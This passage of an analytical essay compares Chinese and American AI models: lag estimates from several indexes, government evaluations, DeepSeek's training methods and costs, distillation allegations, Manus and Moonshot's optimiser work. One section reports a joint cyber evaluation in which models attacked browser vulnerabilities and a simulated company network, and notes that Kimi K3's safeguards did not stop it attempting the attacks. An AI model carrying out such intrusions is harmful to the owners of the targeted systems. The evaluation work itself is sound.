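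CAISI has an interest in the result. Its parent department administers the chip restrictions, and in September 2025 the Commerce Secretary used CAISI's evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But V4 Pro's ECI score, less than a point below GPT-5's, supports CAISI's finding about that model. The eight-month figure can mislead as a measure of China as a whole, because Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points higher on the ECI and was five to six and a half months behind on release.

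CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, were somewhat better for China. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capability as similar to GPT-5.2's, then six months old, and its cyber capability as similar to Opus 4.6's, then four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have seen.

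K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but remained far behind the American leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave the models 41 real vulnerabilities in the software engine that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. The test also included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

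The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is of the models' maximum capabilities. A member of the public would find a smaller difference, because the companies behind the American models block many such requests, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3 looks much closer to the frontier on the index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both less than two months old, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same index and puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

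The results were even more striking on Arena, where users compare different models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8. These rankings record which answers people prefer, and a small lead in preference can't be converted into a lead in months. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, said the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so Axios' headline went further than the company did.

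| Source of the estimate | Chinese or open-weight model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model at each date, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | About 8 |
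| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, one of them non-public | About 6 (cyber: 4) |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

### Why the same model gets different lags

For each of the three named models, the measured lag depends heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. On the three competition mathematics sets that CAISI used, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. But it scored well below both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on two tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, the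 scores were 46%, 63% and 79%.

SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, may be too easy to separate a middling model from a strong one. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on it, close to V4 Pro's 74%, but only 41% on PortBench, which is almost the same pattern as V4 Pro's. DeepSeek could also have tuned its model to the public tests, either deliberately, by training on similar problems, or by accident, if test questions ended up in the training data. But V4 Pro did poorly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are also public.

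The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the score. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

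K3's results suggest that Chinese models can come close to the frontier even on private tests and long tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private set of realistic office tasks that involve thousands of input files. It scored 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574. If the benchmark uses the standard formula for such ratings, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of direct comparisons. But K3 needed nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. It was weaker in other fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, according to scaling01.

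K3's lag therefore depends on how much weight an index gives to each kind of work. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. The 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3 have a similar slant, with 24 on vision and agent tasks and none on cybersecurity, biology or long texts. Neither selection is ideal for a forecast about AI that speeds up AI research. K3's strength in coding is relevant to such a forecast, including its frontier-level score at optimising code for AI chips, but so is its weakness in hard reasoning. We can't tell from any of these scores whether distillation helped to close the gap.

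Index scores also don't account for cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates cost per task by dividing the cost of running its index by the number of tasks. By this measure, K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 at $1.80 but far more than DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04 or GLM-5.2 at $0.32. Fable 5 cost $2.75, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the second-best American model, cost $1.04, only slightly more than K3. American companies also sell cheaper models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost between $0.21 and $0.31 per task, less than GLM-5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

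Efficiency matters in a race because a lab can run more copies of a model on the same chips if each copy needs less compute. Price is only a rough guide to efficiency, as it includes the company's profit or subsidy. Still, CAISI's results suggest that DeepSeek has improved. In September 2025, one American model matched DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average, NIST reported. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, according to CAISI.

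Models that American companies have built but not released could make the real lag longer. Anthropic gave its employees access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, announced it on 7 April and did not make it generally available. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. K3 scores well below that, so counting Mythos Preview does not change the date when the American frontier passed K3, but it does mean that American models reached about 161 earlier than the public releases suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores slightly higher, on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two months after Anthropic's employees got access to it.

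scaling01 suspected in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back, which would make K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Both models came out in September, too late for any of the comparisons with K3 above. More thorough safety testing in the United States might add another month to the lag, in scaling01's estimate. Chinese labs also finish their models some time before releasing them, though, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays would count, and companies rarely disclose the dates needed to work it out.

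## What did DeepSeek invent, and what did its models cost?

The size of the lag does not show how a lab kept it that small. DeepSeek is easier to examine than most labs because it describes its methods in detailed papers and publishes its weights, so outsiders can try the methods and run the models. It does not publish its training data, so the evidence for its claims about data is weaker than for its claims about methods. The evidence for its well-known cost figure of $5.6 million falls somewhere in between.

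### Cheaper attention, experts and arithmetic

When a language model generates a token, its attention layers compare that token with all the earlier ones. The software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them: a key, used to measure the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two earlier remedies, multi-query and grouped-query attention, which shrink the cache by keeping fewer sets of keys and values but perform worse than standard attention.

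Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, stores a compressed version of the keys and values instead. Each layer multiplies the token's internal representation h by a matrix to get a much shorter vector c, and rebuilds the keys k and values v from it with two further matrices:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

The cache holds only c and a small extra key that records the token's position. The model learns all three matrices in training, so it also learns what information to keep. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims performance comparable to standard attention. *LIMINAL* (2025), an outside study of how fast chips can run language models, calls the memory saving dramatic even compared with the grouped-query attention in Meta's Llama.

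DeepSeek's second way of cutting costs, the mixture of experts, predates the company. It splits large blocks of the network into many smaller "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or about 5.5%, for each token. DeepSeek divides the blocks more finely than earlier systems such as Google's GShard did, and has some experts process every token.

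Such models can waste hardware if the routing favours a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which it adds to the expert's score only when choosing where to send a token. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose a token scores 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B, and A is overloaded. Once A's bias falls to −0.03, the token goes to B, but the model still weights B's output by its original score of 0.60. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", which is a slight overstatement because V3 keeps a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

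V3's third saving came from low-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used FP8, an eight-bit format that speeds up calculation and saves memory but increases rounding errors, and kept higher precision for some of the work. Other researchers had already trained models in low precision, and chipmakers had built support for it into their hardware, but DeepSeek claims to be the first to show that FP8 works in training an extremely large model. It also wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate, which leaves them idle less often. These are engineering achievements more than new ideas, but they directly reduced the cost of the training run.

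### Learning from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek's most influential method is for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. A score means little without a baseline, the score the model was expected to get, because some questions are easier than others. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict the score. This "value model" is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation.

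*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers and Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, meaning how much better it did than the group. If only the first of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

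A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct one would get only +0.58, and the wrong one would get −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids this problem by using a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

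GRPO's first gains were modest. It raised a small DeepSeek model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later reported in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that PPO at its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it is simpler and needs less computing power, which matters most to a lab with few chips.

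DeepSeek applied GRPO on a large scale to train R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that models improve when they reason at length, and had said it used reinforcement learning, but it had not published its method. DeepSeek therefore knew the approach could work but had to develop its own method.

R1-Zero started from V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3, and skipped the usual step of training on worked examples. In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. A program rewarded it for correct final answers and, separately, for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

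Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents a sudden increase in "wait" after about step 8,000 as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its work. Part of that increase may instead have come from a change at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer. They report that both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

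R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To produce R1, DeepSeek gathered a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained V3-Base on the result. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the new model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then trained V3-Base on the combined set and finished with more reinforcement learning.

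| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), win rate | 24.7% | 87.6% |

If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 at competition mathematics without any worked examples in post-training. Answers taken from a rival's model could have helped with R1's later gains in coding and writing, but they would not explain its skill at mathematics unless they were already in V3-Base's pretraining text.

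### Sparse attention and V4

Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory needed to store each earlier token, but the model still compares every new token with all of them, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. Older designs often limited attention with a fixed rule, such as a window of recent tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced with V3.2 in late 2025, selects tokens based on their content. A small component called the "lightning indexer" scores the earlier tokens using little computation, and the full attention calculation uses only those with the highest scores. The indexer still has to scan the whole text, so the computation keeps growing with length, but more slowly. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tests a way to narrow that scan.

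With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek combined this selection with compression. In some layers, V4 merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, and the indexer then selects among the entries. In V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, it selects at most 512. Other layers compress much more heavily and then read every remaining entry. At V4-Flash's ratio of 128 to 1, a million tokens shrink to about 7,800 entries. At that length, DeepSeek estimates that the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters for each token.

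V4 also changed how information passes between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a single stream of numbers. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed "hyper-connections", which use several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It fixed this by restricting the mixing matrix to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. If two streams hold the values 2 and 0, a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) gives 1.4 and 0.6, so the total stays at 2. Multiplying such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal however many layers the model has.

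Other parts of V4 came from elsewhere. Jordan and colleagues published Muon, V4's main algorithm for adjusting the weights, in 2024. Like V3, V4 predicts several tokens at once during training, an idea from earlier work by Gloeckle and colleagues. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one model using a published technique.

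DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months, so V4 did not put the company at the frontier. DeepSeek has kept revising its architecture since then. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a 40-layer model with a revised form of compressed attention and a new hierarchical indexer.

### Which methods have other labs taken up?

GRPO has spread further than DeepSeek's other inventions. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere used it in the coding project SWE-RL. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. DeepSeek had published the algorithm almost a year before R1, so that success seems to have done more for GRPO's reputation than the original paper did.

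Researchers have also tested the broader recipe behind R1-Zero. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said that other labs' replication attempts made it "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance. In the same article, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". This is strong praise from an outsider, though Sun's "might" allows that some labs may already have been working on the same idea.

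The evidence that other developers have adopted DeepSeek's attention methods is more mixed. The clearest case is Z.ai, which uses sparse attention in its GLM models. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presents a way to add multi-head latent attention to other developers' existing models. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, also supports sparse attention, but it has to in order to run DeepSeek's own models. Meta's Llama 4 uses a mixture of experts, as V3 does, but Meta could have taken that from the older work that DeepSeek also drew on.

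Adoption by other labs is an imperfect test of originality, because labs take up methods partly for being free and well documented, and DeepSeek's are both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they had equivalents of GRPO or sparse attention before DeepSeek did or copied DeepSeek's. But adoption does show that skilled researchers elsewhere chose DeepSeek's methods over the alternatives available to them, and a lab that only copied finished models would have had little to offer those researchers.

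### What did $5.6 million pay for?

The famous figure for V3's cost comes from a table in the V3 report. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on V3's final training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It later published a similar table for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
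| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **V3, R1-Zero and R1 in total** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

The chip-hours reported for V3 are plausible for a model of its size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, that is roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which a well-run cluster can achieve. It is about a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth in FP8. The check relies on DeepSeek's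 own token count, but anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published weights.

The hourly price is an assumption, and the total cost is proportional to it. At $3 an hour, V3 would have cost $8.4 million, still less than the tens of millions of dollars that rival models supposedly cost, according to Scientific American.

The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data from its cost figure. Because the figure is based on chip hours and a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and any payments for data. It appears to exclude the early R1-type model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training, since R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many chip hours as all of V3's post-training. R1's table omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model with other chips. The excluded work could easily have cost more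 than the final run. Renting V3's cluster of 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $36 million, and the final run used less than a sixth of that time.

Headlines have sometimes overstated DeepSeek's cost claim. The $294,000 it reported for R1 covers only the additional training on top of V3-Base. Someone starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3's pretraining. Scientific American explains this in the body of its article but omits it from the subheading.

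In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total, and people often cite this estimate to rebut the figure of $5.6 million for one training run. But a company can use the same servers for many training runs, for experiments and for serving customers, so DeepSeek could own $1.6 billion worth of servers and still complete one run for $5.6 million. The $1.6 billion estimate is more useful for judging what it takes to build a lab like DeepSeek, and the $5.6 million figure for judging how efficiently the lab trains. Neither supports the popular conclusion that a start-up with $6 million could have matched OpenAI.

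In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI raised a different objection. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they call the $5.6 million misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure does exclude data costs, but the agencies do not estimate them, and their evidence fits the original V3 poorly. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after R1. GPT-5 came out only in August 2025, after the stated period had ended. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" are old enough to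 have been used for the run that cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek could have used some of the others for later versions of V3 and R1.

Buying such data would probably have cost little anyway. R1's 800,000 training examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $260,000 at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent to develop their models. If DeepSeek relied heavily on those models' answers, some of its efficiency came from the American companies' research spending. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an opinion piece in favour of sanctions, likewise argues that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". But V3's smaller cache, sparse use of experts and FP8 arithmetic reduce the cost of training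 or running a model whatever data it learns from.

### What has DeepSeek said about its training data?

DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining data included text written by other companies' models. In an appendix to the revised R1 paper, the company says V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. Some of those pages, it says, contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have picked up knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek also denies intentionally including OpenAI's output in the final phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

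The question came up again during peer review of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published in September 2025. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they again conceded that the base model would have absorbed AI-generated text from the web. Sun found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but thought DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples.

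The denial mentions only OpenAI and covers only reasoning examples. The R1 paper's account is broader, because if DeepSeek's own model generated all 600,000 reasoning examples, as the paper reports, then no other company's model wrote any of them. DeepSeek took many of the remaining 200,000 examples from V3's existing post-training data.

The R1 paper notes that V3-Base had seen a large amount of step-by-step reasoning in its mathematical and programming data, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models, through text collected accidentally from the web. R1-Zero therefore shows that a lab can do without worked examples in post-training, but not that the model's reasoning ability arose without any help from earlier AI. The web could have given only limited help, however, because V3-Base's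 data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Any AI-written solutions in the data came from older and weaker models.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because DeepSeek has released only samples of its data. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* described R1-Zero's training questions as coming from "unknown sources". The revised paper lists 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, for a total of 80,000. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000. The list may describe R1's data and not R1-Zero's, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* presents a published critique that faults the Nature paper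 for disclosing its training data opaquely and for being difficult to reproduce.

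## What do Manus, Kimi and Qwen add to the evidence?

DeepSeek could be an inventive exception in an industry that mostly follows. Critics of *AI 2027* also point to Manus, an AI agent that appeared less than two months after R1, and to the Kimi and Qwen models. If several Chinese companies do original work, forecasters have less reason to assume that China keeps up mainly through theft. Manus is the most famous of these cases, but it is the weakest evidence about training frontier models.

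### Manus ran on other companies' models

Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up, launched the AI agent Manus on 6 March 2025. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as browsing the web, opening files and running code. According to eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?*, the launch video showed Manus screening CVs, researching property and analysing shares. Users needed an invitation code, and sellers reportedly asked 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for one, though ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) left open whether anyone had paid that much.

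Cheng (2025), in *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*, reported the company's claim that Manus had achieved the best results yet on all three difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants. Its self-reported scores were 86.5%, 70.1% and 57.7%, from the easiest level to the hardest, against 74.3%, 69.1% and 47.6% for OpenAI's rival agent, Deep Research. The lead on the middle level was only one point. Early users had mixed experiences, and Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Manus was slow, sometimes crashed before finishing and made factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried it, called it "a half-finished product".

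Ji Yichao, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, soon confirmed that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The company's own contribution was a system around these models that divided the work between separate agents for planning, knowledge and execution. The executing agent could not see the details of the others, which limited how much text it had to handle. Ji also said that Manus relied heavily on open-source technology and would not exist without it.

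The version of Claude that Ji named was almost nine months old. If the GAIA scores are accurate, Butterfly Effect got better results than OpenAI with an older American model by organising the model's work well. That takes skill, but training a model like Claude takes different skills, far more compute and a large research team. Fine-tuning Qwen is much closer to ordinary software development. Manus therefore supports the claim that Chinese companies can build leading products, but offers little evidence either way about whether they can train frontier models.

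### Beijing reverses the sale to Meta

The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in May 2025. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the start-up then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, which allowed its parent company to avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. But IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, reports that its development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan when it was sold to Meta. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launch.

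Meta announced in late December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January and stopped two of the Manus co-founders from leaving the country in March, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale. By then, they had completed it and Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products. Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it was independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

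The Chinese investigation concerned export controls and technology transfer, and Beijing had called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. Officials evidently thought the know-how behind the agent was worth keeping, even though the agent's best model was American. But a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that the decision was also a warning against similar deals and a source of leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump. The order is therefore better evidence of how Beijing intends to control AI companies than of how good Manus is.

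In the *AI 2027* scenario, Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The Manus order is a much milder step in that direction. IBTimes UK quotes Duncan Clark, chairman of the consultancy BDA China, as saying the lesson for founders is that "if you start in China, you stay in China". It also reports that Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance now need government approval to accept American capital. Such rules could keep talented people and their methods in China, but they also deprive start-ups of foreign money and buyers.

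### Moonshot makes training cheaper

Moonshot's Kimi models are better evidence about frontier training, because the company describes in detail how it trained them. One example is its work on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. For about a decade, most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW, which treats every weight as a separate number. Moonshot instead uses Muon, as DeepSeek does for V4. Muon works on whole matrices of weights. Keller Jordan, now a researcher at OpenAI, and others created it during an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026).

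Muon first combines the gradients of recent batches, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error, into a matrix M. It then replaces M with a matrix O that keeps the directions of the change and discards their strengths:

M = UΣVᵀ, O = UVᵀ

U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds the strength of the change in each. If M has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, a simple optimiser moves the weights 100 times as far in the first as in the second. Muon moves them equally far in both, which keeps the model from learning only along a few dominant directions. Calculating O exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a polynomial, which chips can compute quickly.

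Muon's advantage shrank in larger training runs. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Moonshot with one co-author at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes two remedies. Some weights had kept growing, so the researchers added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They also corrected the size of the updates, which had made large matrices learn too slowly and small ones too fast. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, Muon's typical change to a weight is 1/√max(A, B), which is 0.1 if the longer side is 100 and 0.01 if it is 10,000. Multiplying each update by 0.2√max(A, B) brings the typical change to 0.2 for every matrix, close to what AdamW produces.

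In these experiments, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute. If that saving holds in frontier training runs, it would help almost as much as doubling the number of chips used for pretraining. In *AI 2027*, the leading American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's. But Moonshot published the method and its code, so the method gives China no lasting advantage over American labs that adopt it.

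Later tests support the method, though not necessarily the size of the saving. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimisers on two models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and its results kept improving with larger batches while AdamW's did not. The largest of these runs used about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a sixtieth of what Moonshot used to pretrain its much larger Kimi K2. Nvidia also measured how much Muon's extra calculations slow training, using K2 as a test model. Its chips did about 2% less of the ordinary training work per second with Muon than with AdamW, so even a modest reduction in the amount of training needed would outweigh the slowdown.

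### Keeping a trillion-parameter run stable

Moonshot encountered another problem when it scaled Muon up further. A model scores an earlier token's relevance by multiplying that token's key k by a matching list of numbers for the current token, the query q:

score = q · k / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the highest scores soon exceeded 1,000. The model converts scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, so when scores are that large, a small relative change can shift nearly all the attention from one token to another. The error may then jump, and sometimes training fails.

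One known remedy, normalising the keys, did not suit Kimi K2 because K2 uses DeepSeek's latent attention, which never computes the full keys when the model is running. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, therefore introduced QK-Clip. After each training step, the software finds the highest score S in each attention head, one of the parallel units that calculate attention. If S is above 100, it multiplies the matrices that produce the queries and keys by √(100/S) each. For a score of 400, this halves both the queries and the keys, which reduces the score to 100. Moonshot reports that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. The highest scores stayed at the limit early on and settled below it after about 30% of the run.

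QK-Clip is useful evidence on where know-how comes from. Distillation passes on a model's skills and knowledge, so no lab could have learned a fix for a problem in the training process from a rival model's answers. A spy could in principle have stolen the method, but the problem arose from an unusual combination of Muon and latent attention, and Moonshot documented the failure and the fix.

The rest of K2 is a careful modification of DeepSeek-V3. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 but kept eight active, because its experiments showed that sparser models learn more efficiently. With one expert in 48 active, a model reached a given error with 41% less compute than with one in eight active. Moonshot also halved the attention heads from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have reduced the error by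 only about 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the computation needed to run K2 on a 128,000-token text by 83%.

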